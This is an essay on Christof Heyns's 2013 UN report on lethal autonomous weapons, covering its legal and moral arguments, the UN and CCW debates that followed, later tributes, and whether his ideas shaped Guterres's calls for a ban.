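# Christof Heyns's legacy in the campaign against autonomous weapons

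## The 2013 report and Heyns's case against machines that decide to kill

Christof Heyns (1959–2021) was a South African human rights lawyer and a professor at the University of Pretoria. From 2010 to 2016 he was the United Nations Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states, appoints Special Rapporteurs as independent experts to report on one subject each. Heyns's work on unlawful killing covered police shootings, the death penalty and armed drones. In 2013 he devoted his annual report to weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. He called them lethal autonomous robotics, or LARs, but they are now usually called autonomous weapons systems.

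Two bodies of law are relevant to his argument. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, allows soldiers to kill enemy fighters. But they must tell fighters from civilians (distinction), and they must not attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military gain (proportionality). International human rights law also protects life in peacetime, when it is stricter. A police officer may intentionally kill only when nothing else will save another life from an imminent threat.

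The UN also divides the subject between the Human Rights Council, which deals with human rights, and disarmament bodies, which deal with arms treaties. The most relevant treaty is the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. It had 117 parties in 2013 and has 128 today. They make decisions by consensus, so a single state can block one.

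### Who is in the loop

Heyns's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013, A/HRC/23/47) used a definition of lethal autonomous robotics (LARs) endorsed by both the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch, which wanted a ban. It then classified weapons by the human's role (paras 38–41). A drone pilot is "in the loop", because the drone does not fire until the pilot decides. A supervisor who watches the machine and can override it is "on the loop". With LARs, the human is "out of the loop", though people still programme the goals and switch the weapon on.

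Heyns put little trust in the middle position. A machine may choose a target in nanoseconds, using data the supervisor has no practical way to inspect, so a veto may be worth little. He counted such systems as LARs too.

Heyns wrote that no state had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy, but that some existing systems came close. The US Navy's Phalanx gun automatically engages incoming missiles, and Israel's Harpy seeks out and destroys radar emitters. But when governments debated the report, the US delegate observed that the Aegis and Patriot missile defences, in service for decades, already met its definition. In 2024, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots: New UN Report Urges Treaty by 2026* still described the autonomy in existing weapons as limited in duration, area and setting.

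### Whether machines can obey the law

If LARs cannot comply with humanitarian law, they are prohibited weapons. Supporters of the technology argued that their compliance should be measured against the conduct of the soldiers who would otherwise make the decision, which Heyns remarked is not always a very high standard.

Heyns saw problems with robots applying both main rules, distinction and proportionality (paras 63–74). To apply distinction, a robot would have to recognise when a soldier is wounded or surrendering. It would also have to identify insurgents by their behaviour, since they wear no uniform. Proportionality looked harder still, because a target's value changes from moment to moment and lawyers judge attacks by notions such as "common sense" and the "reasonable military commander". Nobody knew how to turn those notions into code, or whether it would ever be possible.

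Heyns made substantial concessions. He accepted that robots would typically not act out of revenge, panic, anger, spite, prejudice or fear, and that they do not rape (para 54). A frightened soldier facing an unknown figure may shoot first, whereas a robot can move closer and fire only when fired upon (para 69). It can also leave a digital trail for investigators. So Heyns declined to say that LARs could never comply with the law. He thought a system that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might comply, but not one that has to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes (para 74). He concluded that compliance was foreseeable in certain circumstances, especially alongside human soldiers (para 109). Taken alone, this part of his case supports restricting particular uses, and Heyns himself asked whether situations could be sorted into permitted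 and prohibited ones.

Heyns then turned to responsibility (paras 75–81). A robot has no moral agency, so it makes no sense to hold it to account, and he considered which people might be held responsible instead. Commanders are liable for subordinates' crimes when they knew or should have known of them and did nothing, but Heyns questioned whether a commander would understand the programming well enough to have known. Victims might sue the programmer or the manufacturer, but probably no single person understands how all the components interact, and the victims would have to sue from abroad, often without money. If no one can be held responsible, the result is impunity, and Heyns held that such a weapon would be both unethical and unlawful.

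The "if" is important because Heyns immediately went on to list possible remedies: assigning responsibility in advance, recording and reviewing every lethal use, splitting liability between several parties, and amending the rules on command. He did not show that these would fail. The gap in responsibility is therefore an argument against using such weapons under the law as it stood, and less clearly an argument against the weapons themselves.

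The report gave police use only four paragraphs (82–85), though the subject came to dominate Heyns's later reports. The use of drones had already spread from recognised battlefields to the killing of suspects elsewhere, and he expected the same to happen with LARs. Governments could also use them against demonstrators and domestic enemies. He cited the observation that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups. Human rights law also sets stricter conditions for killing than the law of war does, so its conditions would be harder for machines to meet.

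### Whether they should decide at all

The best argument for autonomous weapons is that they might save lives. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed an "ethical governor", a component that would keep a robot's fire within the rules of war. Several American lawyers opposed a ban on related grounds. Michael Schmitt, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, accused Human Rights Watch of confusing weapons that are unlawful in themselves with unlawful uses of lawful weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) added that a ban based on speculation could rule out uses that harm civilians less than the alternatives. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, called this the "less visible" risk. It is hard to see because nobody can identify the civilians whom an undeveloped weapon would have spared.

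Kevin Jon Heller restated the argument in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) and made its test strictly relative. Under his version, an autonomous weapon is permissible in a given situation only if it can comply with the law at least as well as humans.

Heyns reported the view that rejecting the technology could itself be a failure to protect life, and even the view that states might one day have a duty to use it. In paragraph 92, he argued that even if lethal autonomous robots can comply with international humanitarian law and save lives on average, one must still ask whether it is "inherently wrong to let autonomous machines decide who and when to kill". If it is, he wrote in paragraph 93, no level of technical competence can justify using them.

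This shifts the argument from civilians to enemy fighters. The law of war already permits killing them, so a fighter's objection to the machine has to concern who, or what, made the decision. In paragraph 94, Heyns traced the objection to a belief that a human being must decide to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost. Machines "lack morality and mortality", he wrote, and so should not have life and death powers over humans. He added in paragraph 97 that although soldiers are capable of depravity, some show more mercy than the law demands, and a machine built to meet the legal minimum cannot do the same.

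Someone who judges weapons by how many people they kill will reply that the dead gain nothing from their killer's deliberation. Heyns also weakened the point by claiming a moment of deliberation only "in those cases where it may be feasible", and an artillery crew firing at a map reference deliberates little. But even then, somebody chose to fire at that place and has to live with it. Heyns and his critics disagree mainly about whether that is worth a higher death toll, and more data on accuracy will not resolve the disagreement. He developed his argument further, in terms of human dignity, in a 2017 article.

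### A pause, not a ban

Heyns asked for a suspension rather than a ban, although a ban would be the obvious request if letting machines decide to kill is inherently wrong. In paragraph 113 he recommended that the Human Rights Council call on every state to declare a moratorium of its own. It would cover at least building and testing LARs, acquiring them or passing them on, and deploying or using them, and would last until states had agreed on an international framework. The list omits research, and elsewhere he had acknowledged that the freedom of science is a strong reason not to regulate it. In paragraph 114 he asked the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene a high-level panel of experts from fields including robotics, military operations and philosophy, which would propose a framework and publish its report within a year. The request strengthened a proposal that his predecessor,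 Philip Alston, had made in 2010.

Heyns wanted a pause mostly because of timing. People know little about a technology's risks before it exists, and once it does, vested interests may block control. He also put the burden of proof on those who want to deploy LARs to show that specific uses should be allowed in particular circumstances (para 109). This could permit some uses that paragraphs 92 to 94, read strictly, would rule out. Heyns never quite reconciled the two positions in the report, and perhaps he did not want to, since governments on both sides of the moral question could accept a pause.

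In their reply on the website Lawfare, *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Anderson and Waxman credited Heyns with presenting the other side better than most advocates of a ban, but they rejected both of his proposals. They thought existing law was an adequate baseline and a UN human rights office was the wrong body to lead. They argued that it would be hard in practice to separate "autonomous" from "highly automated" weapons under a moratorium, and that it would attract the states that had invested least in such weapons but few of those that had invested most.

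### The Council debate and the CCW's decision

Heyns presented the report on 30 May 2013. "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter," he said in a press statement that Benjamin Wittes reprinted in *UN Special Rapporteur Calls for Moratorium on Lethal Autonomous Robots* (2013). The debate that followed was the first on the subject in any multilateral forum, according to Mary Wareham's *Report on outreach on the UN report on ‘lethal autonomous robotics’* (2013). Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that had begun campaigning for a ban that April. Her transcript includes statements by 19 states on their own behalf and others on behalf of the European Union, the Organization of the Islamic Conference and the Latin American and Caribbean group. Other counts go as high as 24 states, the figure given in *States discuss UN expert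 report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013), by the British group Article 36.

Nobody opposed further discussion. On substance the speakers spread out:

- Pakistan wanted to go beyond moratoria to a ban, on the model of the CCW protocol that outlawed blinding lasers. Its delegate took up Heyns's argument that when one side bears only economic costs, the fighting is no longer war but one-sided killing.
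- Sierra Leone and Cuba endorsed the moratorium.
- Brazil and Switzerland supported an expert panel. Germany wanted more transparency about new weapons, and China wanted more study.
- The United Kingdom considered existing law sufficient and would not support a ban. Article 36 recorded it as rejecting the moratorium as well, though the words its delegate spoke mention only a ban.

Anderson and Waxman had a point about which countries would sign up. Neither Cuba nor Sierra Leone was among the six countries that the campaign itself named that year as advanced in developing such weapons.

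States disagreed more sharply over venue. The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and even Austria, which was sympathetic, thought the Human Rights Council was the wrong place to discuss the issue. France said it had no such weapons and did not intend to acquire any, questioned the need for Heyns's panel and proposed the CCW instead. Brazil also suggested the CCW for any future rules, but wanted the Council to keep examining the issue from a human rights perspective.

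The CCW took the subject up within six months. Its French chair, Ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, circulated a draft mandate on 11 November, and on 15 November the parties agreed to hold four days of informal expert talks in May 2014 on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". Mia Gandenberger's *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (2013) describes the dispute over this wording. Cuba wanted to delete "emerging technologies", but Israel and the United States refused. China then proposed adding "existing" technologies, also without success. The mandate thus covered future weapons rather than those already in service. It contained no moratorium and no obligation beyond a chair's report. The campaign's *Nations agree to take on killer robots!* (2013) counted 44 countries that had spoken publicly on the issue since May, but Gandenberger noted only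 a few delegations, Brazil among them, that drew attention to Heyns's report.

### From moratorium towards prohibition

In his next report to the Council, dated April 2014, Heyns welcomed the CCW's decision as "an important and serious step forward" (extract in Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2014). But he worried that the discussion would leave out human rights, and he asked the Council to stay involved. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom reported that Brazil and Pakistan agreed with him in that June's debate, while Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted to leave the matter to disarmament forums.

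Heyns then turned to police use of unmanned weapons in *Extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2014), his report to the UN General Assembly that August. He described products already on offer, such as a South African drone for controlling crowds. He argued that police officers have a much stronger duty than soldiers to weigh each case before using force, and that a drone generally cannot arrest anyone. Using unmanned weapons against striking mine workers, even less lethal weapons, could easily look like "less than human treatment", he wrote. He also regretted using the term "lethal", which had unduly narrowed the discussion by leaving out weapons meant to injure or subdue. He called for "serious consideration" of whether autonomous weapons could be lawful at all in law enforcement, and for an expert group to examine the question, but not for a ban.

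Heyns called for a prohibition in the *Joint report of the Special Rapporteurs* (2016), which he wrote with Maina Kiai, the Special Rapporteur on freedom of peaceful assembly and of association. Paragraph 67(f) reads: "Autonomous weapons systems that require no meaningful human control should be prohibited". This appears in a list of recommendations on the policing of assemblies, between a rule against automatic firearms and one on dispersing crowds. The supporting text, in paragraph 56, also concerns law enforcement officials, who must remain "personally in control" of any release of force. Read alone, the recommendation has no limits of place or purpose, and the campaign announced it under the headline *UN rapporteurs call for ban*. Heyns's case for prohibition was always strongest in policing, where his concession about a weapon that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield did not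 apply.

The condition in the sentence, "meaningful human control", is also new. It requires a person to keep real control over each use of force, and it does not appear in the 2013 report. Article 36 and the rest of the campaign were already using the standard that year, and Heyns adopted it afterwards. In June 2014 he told his institute at Pretoria that he hoped to set out its elements in his next General Assembly report (*Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems on the agenda...*), but that report's passages on unmanned weapons do not define it. *CCW Report, Vol. 3, No. 5*, from Reaching Critical Will, summarises his remarks at the CCW's expert meeting in April 2016. He argued there that capturing a person is also a use of force, and that a machine that does so without meaningful human control raises the same concerns as one that kills.

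## Tributes after his death and the claim that he founded the UN debate

Heyns died on 28 March 2021, aged 62, after a heart attack while walking in the mountains at Stellenbosch. Most tributes dealt with his work on policing, protest and the African human rights system. Amnesty International published the memories of twelve colleagues, of whom only Rasha Abdul-Rahim, the director of Amnesty Tech, mentioned autonomous weapons. She wrote that his "seminal" report had put the weapons' human rights risks on the agenda.

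The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots made larger claims. In its tribute, *In Memoriam, Christof Heyns*, Clare Conboy wrote that he was "the first to bring formal international attention" to lethal autonomous robotics, through his 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. She added that only a few days before his death he had recorded a video for the campaign, urging governments to heed scientists' call on the issue. He was therefore still working with the campaign more than four years after leaving the post of Special Rapporteur.

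Bonnie Docherty, who worked on autonomous weapons at Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School, wrote in the Harvard Law School Human Rights Program's *In Memoriam* that Heyns had prompted countries to begin deliberations in "a major disarmament forum", meaning the CCW. This is harder to establish than who came first. The CCW did act within months of the Council's debate, but the campaign was lobbying the same governments at the time, and few delegations mentioned Heyns's report when the CCW took its decision. Also in 2013, a United Nations advisory board on disarmament suggested considering such weapons in either the CCW or a structured dialogue between governments. Heyns probably helped bring about the talks, but how much is difficult to say. Docherty also credited him with explicitly calling for a ban in 2016, but did not mention that he did so in a list of recommendations on policing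 assemblies.

Thomas Probert, who had advised Heyns at the UN, was more careful. In an obituary that the University of Pretoria republished, he wrote that the 2013 report was "at least partly responsible" for ensuring that a human rights perspective would be central to the international response. This claim was about what the debate would contain, and in 2021 it was still partly a prediction. Heyns had worried in 2014 that the CCW would leave human rights out.

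The Centre of Governance and Human Rights at Cambridge counted the report among his "ground-breaking" ones. Its tribute, *In Memory of Professor Christof Heyns (1959-2021)*, also includes a recollection by Matt Mahmoudi, who had talked with him for a student podcast about whether human rights law exerts a "gravitational pull" on states towards regulating autonomous weapons. Mahmoudi remembered that Heyns was honest about the limits of the law but still worked through it pragmatically. In Daily Maverick's *Professor Christof Heyns was a mensch devoted to developing leaders*, the former South African politician Raenette Taljaard connected his UN work with the prospect of algorithms making life and death decisions.

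UN bodies honoured him in more general terms. On 28 June 2021, the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, held a minute of silence for Heyns, who had been a member from 2017 to 2020. Its chair, Photini Pazartzis, said his expert knowledge had left its mark on the committee's work to protect victims. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee opens online one hundred and thirty-second session* (2021) does not mention autonomous weapons. Agnès Callamard, his successor as Special Rapporteur, wrote in her last report to the United Nations that she had tried to emulate and build on his legacy. Her successor, Morris Tidball-Binz, paid special tribute to him at the Human Rights Council, according to the Geneva Centre's *HRC47 Looking Back at Week 2* (2021).

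### The memorial volume

Pretoria University Law Press, which Heyns had helped to found, published a book of essays about him on 10 January 2022, which would have been his 63rd birthday. The book, *A Life Interrupted* (Viljoen, Fombad and colleagues, 2022), contains 38 chapters by relatives, friends and fellow scholars. Only one has autonomous weapons in its title. In it, Thompson Chengeta, who had assisted Heyns with the 2013 report, discusses whether the CCW is the right place to make law on such weapons.

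*Christof at the UN*, a chapter by Cecile Aptel, Probert and colleagues, is more useful for judging the campaign's claim because its authors knew the institutions from inside. Aptel was deputy director of the UN's disarmament research institute, and her co-author Yuval Shany had chaired the Human Rights Committee. The chapter describes autonomous weapons as the debate with which Heyns's years as Special Rapporteur "will most lastingly be identified". It also says that he inherited the issue from his predecessor, Philip Alston.

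The obituaries mostly passed over Heyns's work between the Human Rights Council and the CCW. After 2013 he took part in the CCW's meetings as a representative from the Council, and he carried concerns between the two bodies for the rest of his mandate. He pressed the disarmament diplomats on accountability, dignity and the use of autonomous systems outside armed conflict. He also argued that states with no plans to build such weapons, including African states, should have a part in decisions about them. Few other people were in a position to do this sustained work, though it does not amount to founding the debate.

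Other commemorations have had less to do with weapons. In September 2021 the organisers of the African Human Rights Moot Court Competition, a mock trial contest he had started, renamed it after him, as Frans Viljoen recounts in the Centre for Human Rights' *Christof Heyns In Memoriam* (2021). Kanel and Murphy came closer to the subject with a post for the Global Campus of Human Rights, which they made from a recording of his 2020 lecture in a session on human rights and technology.

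### Alston's report and other precursors

Heyns acknowledged that his predecessor, Alston, had raised the issue before him. In paragraph 35 of the 2013 report, he wrote that Alston had examined the same weapons in 2010 and called for an expert group, a proposal he was now repeating and strengthening. Shortly before his death, he, Alston, Sarah Knuckey and Probert published a compendium of the two Special Rapporteurs' work. Its chapter on *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems* attributes the first mention of the issue to Alston.

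Alston had devoted a section to lethal robots in his August 2010 report to the United Nations General Assembly (A/65/321). He complained that human rights and humanitarian organisations had hardly examined the subject, and offered some reasons. Much of the information stayed within military research establishments, and few human rights experts understood the technology. Anything that sounded like science fiction seemed out of place in a human rights report. He also expected rich countries to build the machines and poorer ones to suffer most of the harm.

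Many of the systems Alston described were remotely controlled, such as armed ground robots and Predator drones. But he foresaw robots that could target and kill without direct human control, and described the move from humans "in the loop" to humans "on the loop" that Heyns later analysed. He classed Israel's Harpy as a weapon whose targets a person chooses, whereas Heyns described it in 2013 as close to fully autonomous. Alston was also more hopeful than Heyns about design. He saw no inherent reason why engineers could not build human rights and humanitarian law into the new machines from the start, if someone pressed them to.

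Heyns had taken over the post by the time the report reached the General Assembly's human rights committee, and he presented the proposal on 22 October 2010. According to Reuters' *UN urged to set up panel on ethics of robot weapons* (2010), he asked Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon to convene government representatives, human rights experts, philosophers, scientists and developers. One of their questions would be whether lethal force should ever be fully automated. Reuters attributed the report to Heyns, although the sentences it quoted from the report are Alston's, and treated the report as an apparent reference to American drone strikes in Pakistan. That reading may help to explain why so little came of the proposal, since drone strikes were already killing people in 2010 and fully autonomous weapons were still a forecast.

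Conboy's claim is wrong as worded, because Alston had put the issue into a formal UN document three years earlier and Heyns himself had taken it to a committee of the General Assembly. WILPF's *Discussing Killer Robots at the Human Right Council* (2014) contains a similar mistake, describing the 2013 report as the first by a Special Rapporteur on executions to address autonomous weapons. ICLA, Heyns's own institute at Pretoria, was more precise in 2014 when it credited him with putting the issue on the Human Rights Council's agenda.

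Two documents from November 2012 also preceded his report, which cited both. On 19 November Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban. Two days later the US Department of Defense issued a directive requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgement" over autonomous weapons. These are weaker counterexamples than Alston's report because one came from a private organisation and the other set policy for a single country. Heyns was also working on the subject before either appeared. He had already told the Council in 2012 that such technologies were spreading without enough study from a human rights perspective, and had promised to do more research. In October 2012 New York University's law school hosted an expert consultation for him.

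Still, he learned from the people who were about to launch the campaign. Docherty recalled him "peppering" her with questions about her clinic's work on autonomous weapons when he was a visiting fellow at Harvard in 2012. Academics had taken up the issue even earlier. Alston's footnotes include a 2007 article by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, "Automated Killers and the Computing Profession".

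Heyns wrote the first UN report devoted to these weapons, and it led to the first debate about them among states. Special Rapporteurs present their annual reports to the Council in person and governments respond, so a report on a single subject gives every delegation a reason to work out a position on it. Alston had earlier written a few pages on robots, but in a report that also covered the CIA's targeted killings, which were a more pressing dispute.

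The evidence that the 2013 debate was the first comes largely from the campaign's own members. Article 36 described it that way afterwards, and Human Rights Watch's *US Take Lead Against Lethal Robotic Weapons* (2013) had announced it in similar terms the day before it was due. Both organisations had an interest in calling it the first. But the obvious earlier candidate is the October 2010 meeting of the General Assembly committee, and Reuters reported no response from any government to what Heyns said there.

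### What became of his recommendations

A Special Rapporteur can only make recommendations, while the Human Rights Council acts through resolutions that governments propose and adopt. Several influential governments had said in 2013 that the subject belonged elsewhere. The Council neither called for national moratoria nor asked the High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene the expert panel.

In June 2014, a year after the debate, 32 states spoke after Heyns presented his next report, and by WILPF's count only nine speakers mentioned autonomous weapons. The Council renewed his mandate for three more years, but campaigners were still asking it to act on the weapons. Heyns kept asking too, and in his last report to the General Assembly, in September 2016, he argued that the Council had to stay involved because disarmament bodies do not deal with domestic policing in the same way, which would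 leave a "protection gap".

Heyns's best example of a national moratorium was the American directive of 2012, which predated his report. In paragraph 108 he praised it as "a form of moratorium" because it barred the development and fielding of these weapons unless officials followed set procedures. This description was generous, since a rule under which officials can approve a weapon is closer to a licensing system than to a moratorium. He had more success with the Human Rights Committee, which is separate from the Council. According to Aptel and colleagues, he was heavily involved in drafting the Committee's later call for a moratorium on the use of lethal autonomous weapons.

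The 2010 proposal was for the Secretary-General to convene a panel that included government representatives. In 2013 Heyns wanted the High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene a panel of experts instead. This would have placed the panel in the part of the UN where the United States, the United Kingdom and others did not want the discussion. The change does not fully explain why the panel was never convened, though, since the 2010 proposal had evidently not produced one either. The Council did order an expert panel discussion in March 2014, but on armed drones.

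The CCW's talks did some of the panel's work. Specialists in robotics, law and philosophy spoke there, and governments examined the technology and the law. But an independent panel could have published a proposal that some governments disliked, which the CCW's consensus rule prevents the talks from doing.

Heyns also wanted more openness about weapons reviews. Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. They conduct these reviews themselves and need not disclose the results. Heyns accepted that limit but asked states to be as open as possible, including about the metrics they use to test robotic systems, and at least to explain their procedure (para 120). The eleven guiding principles that the CCW's parties endorsed in 2019 restate the duty to review new weapons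 but do not require states to publish anything about how they do it.

States responded best to the least demanding of Heyns's four recommendations to them, which was to take part in international debate (para 121). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013) urged every country to endorse all four, and dozens of governments joined the debate within months. The debate was supposed to lead to an international framework. When Heyns died, almost eight years after he presented his report, the CCW's parties were still discussing what a framework should contain and had agreed on nothing legally binding.

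## His arguments in the Secretary-General's calls and in human rights bodies

António Guterres became UN Secretary-General in January 2017 and has called for limits on autonomous weapons in most years since. He often repeats a sentence about machines with the power to take human lives that sounds much like paragraph 94 of Heyns's 2013 report, though it is unclear whether he got it from Heyns.

### From a ban to a deadline

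In his disarmament agenda of May 2018, Guterres offered to help states draw up new measures, possibly including "legally binding arrangements", to keep humans in control of the use of force, according to Stop Killer Robots' *UN head calls for a ban* (2018). That September he told the General Assembly that the prospect of machines with "the discretion and power to take human life" was morally repugnant, as Xinhua (2018) reported. He did not call for a ban until 5 November, at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. According to the United Nations text of that speech, he called such machines politically unacceptable and morally repugnant and said international law should ban them.

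In the same speech he doubted that treaties were much use for governing technology. He said everything would have changed by the time states had drafted, approved and ratified a convention, and he preferred looser "platforms" that could agree on codes of conduct. He later made an exception for autonomous weapons, using them in a United Nations speech on artificial intelligence as his example of a case that needs binding law.

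His requests to the diplomats in Geneva were milder. In March 2019 Guterres sent a message to the Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body where states have discussed the weapons since 2017. In *Machines Capable of Taking Lives without Human Involvement Are Unacceptable*, he repeated that international law should prohibit such machines. But he noted that some delegations wanted new law and others political measures or guidelines, and he left it to them to narrow their differences. In December 2021 he encouraged the CCW's Review Conference to plan for "restrictions on the use of certain types of autonomous weapons", as NDTV reported. His moral judgement had not changed, but he may have asked for less because the CCW can only do what all its parties accept.

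In July 2023, Guterres recommended in *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy paper on international security, that states conclude a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons by 2026. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the recommendation at once. Guterres repeated the deadline that October in a joint appeal with Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and Human Rights Watch (2023) traced the date to the July paper. *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General* urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict, and gave those controlled by machine learning as an example. For all other autonomous weapons, it called for limits on where, when and for how long an armed force may use them, on the targets and on the scale of force. A person would also have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

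Guterres repeated the 2026 date in his August 2024 report (A/79/88). In the passage that Human Rights Watch quoted, he asked for a prohibition on weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law. In his May 2025 message, *Lethal Autonomous Weapon System ‘Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant and Should Be Banned’*, he said the report had shown wide agreement that human control over force is essential and that time for preventive action is running out.

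Guterres continued to call for a ban in 2026. TechRadar's *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped* reported one such call in July, after a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. But he stopped setting a deadline. In a second joint appeal, on 25 August, Guterres and Spoljaric wrote that negotiations "must begin now", but gave no date for finishing them. PBS noted that they stopped short of a blanket ban. On 16 November, in a video message to the CCW's next Review Conference, Guterres asked states only to "move towards negotiating" an instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reported that the conference fell short of that too. Three days after it ended, Guterres again called for urgent negotiations,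 according to *U.N. urges responsible AI use and safeguards against autonomous weapons* (Deeb, 2026).

### The two sentences side by side

In the 2019 version of his call, Guterres objected to machines "with the power and discretion to take lives without human involvement". Heyns wrote in paragraph 94 that machines lack morality and mortality and so should not have "life and death powers over humans".

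Heyns and Guterres were both talking about machines with power over life, but Guterres's word "discretion" excludes landmines, which can kill but make no choices. Heyns, by contrast, went on to say that the same objection was among the reasons for banning landmines, citing the philosopher Peter Asaro.

Heyns opposed autonomous weapons on the grounds that a machine has no morals and cannot die. Guterres called them "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant" but gave no reason in that sentence.

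Heyns also asked for more human participation than Guterres did. He argued that a human being somewhere has to decide to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost. Guterres's phrase "without human involvement" sets a looser test, because an officer who switches a weapon on and walks away is involved in what follows without having decided to kill anyone in particular. In 2025 Guterres said "without human control" instead, which is closer to the standard of meaningful human control that Heyns had adopted by 2016.

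Heyns and Guterres differed most in the remedies they proposed. Heyns first asked each state to pause while states worked out a framework, whereas Guterres asked for a prohibition in international law and, from 2023, for restrictions on whatever the prohibition did not cover. Heyns had also moved toward a prohibition. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), he wrote that the debate had advanced far enough for a firmer view. He argued that states should ban weapons without meaningful human control, and he saw no special reason to ban the rest. The 2023 appeal also separates weapons to be banned from weapons to be permitted, though Heyns was less strict about the permitted ones. He thought that closeness in time and space helps to determine whether human control is meaningful, but he did not propose limits on duration and area for every permitted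 weapon.

### Who else could have supplied the idea

A citation would be the best evidence that Guterres drew on Heyns. The next best would be a phrase that two people are unlikely to have come up with independently. A shared argument is the weakest evidence, since people often reach the same conclusion on their own.

Guterres named neither Heyns nor his report in the Lisbon speech, the 2019 message, the two joint appeals or the message of May 2025. This is weak evidence against Heyns's influence, because speeches and appeals seldom credit anyone. Guterres came closest in October 2023, when he and Spoljaric referred to more than a decade of discussions within the United Nations and listed the Human Rights Council first among the places where these were held. They very probably had the Council's debate on Heyns's report in mind, since it had taken place ten years and four months earlier. In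 the 2026 appeal they credited only the General Assembly and the CCW's expert group.

Those five texts share no distinctive phrase with Heyns either. Neither "morality and mortality" nor "dignity", the word on which he built his later case, occurs in any of them. Guterres did speak of "life and death decisions", but so did nearly everyone else in the debate. The remaining link is the shared argument that a machine should not decide to kill people.

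Heyns credited others with that argument. In paragraph 31 of the 2013 report, he attributed to critics the view that robots should not "be granted the power to decide who should live and die". He cited Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* and mentioned the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group formed to promote a ban. The wording in paragraph 31 is at least as close to Guterres's as anything in paragraph 94. In paragraph 90, Heyns credited Asaro with the claim that humanitarian law implicitly requires a human to make the decision to use lethal force and forbids delegating it to an automated process. Guterres made Asaro's point as much as Heyns's when he said in 2025 that "we cannot delegate life-or-death decisions to machines".

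Others had more direct routes to the Secretary-General. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, had urged him to call for a ban since he took office. On 18 October 2018, less than three weeks before the Lisbon speech, Asaro delivered its statement to the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, and asked for a ban treaty. The next day the *New York Times* quoted Austria's ambassador, Thomas Hajnoczi, objecting that a machine has no "measure of moral judgment or mercy", which is more or less Heyns's reason. Botswana told the same committee that month that states should not abdicate to machines decisions about taking human lives. All this comes from Stop Killer Robots, which had an interest in showing how far its message had spread, but the speeches were public.

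The treaty request has a similar history. In its submission for the *New Agenda for Peace*, Stop Killer Robots (2023) asked for immediate negotiations and counted 90 states in favour of a binding instrument. The division into prohibited and restricted weapons appeared in an appeal that the head of the Red Cross signed with Guterres. ICRC (2026) still recommends this "two-tier" approach and says the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons. The Red Cross is therefore a likelier source than Heyns for the 2023 formula. Heyns may have influenced Guterres indirectly, through a campaign he was still helping days before his death, but this is only a plausible guess.

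### A committee on which he sat, and others on which he did not

The evidence is much better for the Human Rights Committee. In late October 2018 the Committee adopted General Comment 36, its interpretation of the right to life. In paragraph 65 it said states should not develop or operate autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgement until it is established that their use conforms with the right to life and other international law.

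Heyns was a member of the Committee at the time. His former colleagues say he was heavily involved in drafting this passage, and because one of them, Yuval Shany, sat on the Committee with him, their account is stronger evidence than a citation would be. The passage is also consistent with his own arguments. It puts the burden of proof on those who want the weapons, as Heyns had in 2013, and its mention of compassion recalls his point that some soldiers show more mercy than the law demands.

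The General Comment is still a committee's text, and weaker than what Heyns believed by then. It allows a state to go ahead once someone has shown that the weapon complies with the law, whereas Heyns had argued a year earlier that no such showing could justify full autonomy. Guterres cannot have taken his sentence from the General Comment, because he had already used most of that sentence in September.

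The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the African Charter, had addressed the subject three years earlier in its General Comment 3 (2015), also on the right to life. It said that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets or using force "should be subject to meaningful human control", and that armed forces should consider new weapons technologies only if these better protect the right to life of the people affected.

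Heyns had links with the Commission and addressed its October 2012 session on cooperation between UN and African Union experts. But when he quoted the General Comment in 2017, he cited it as an authority and did not claim any part in writing it. Heyns and the Commission both used the phrase "meaningful human control", which he credited to the British group Article 36. The Commission used it before he put it into his own recommendation of 2016. If anything, the visible borrowing was by Heyns, who cited the Commission for the idea that the right to life protects a "dignified life". That does not rule out his having helped to write the comment.

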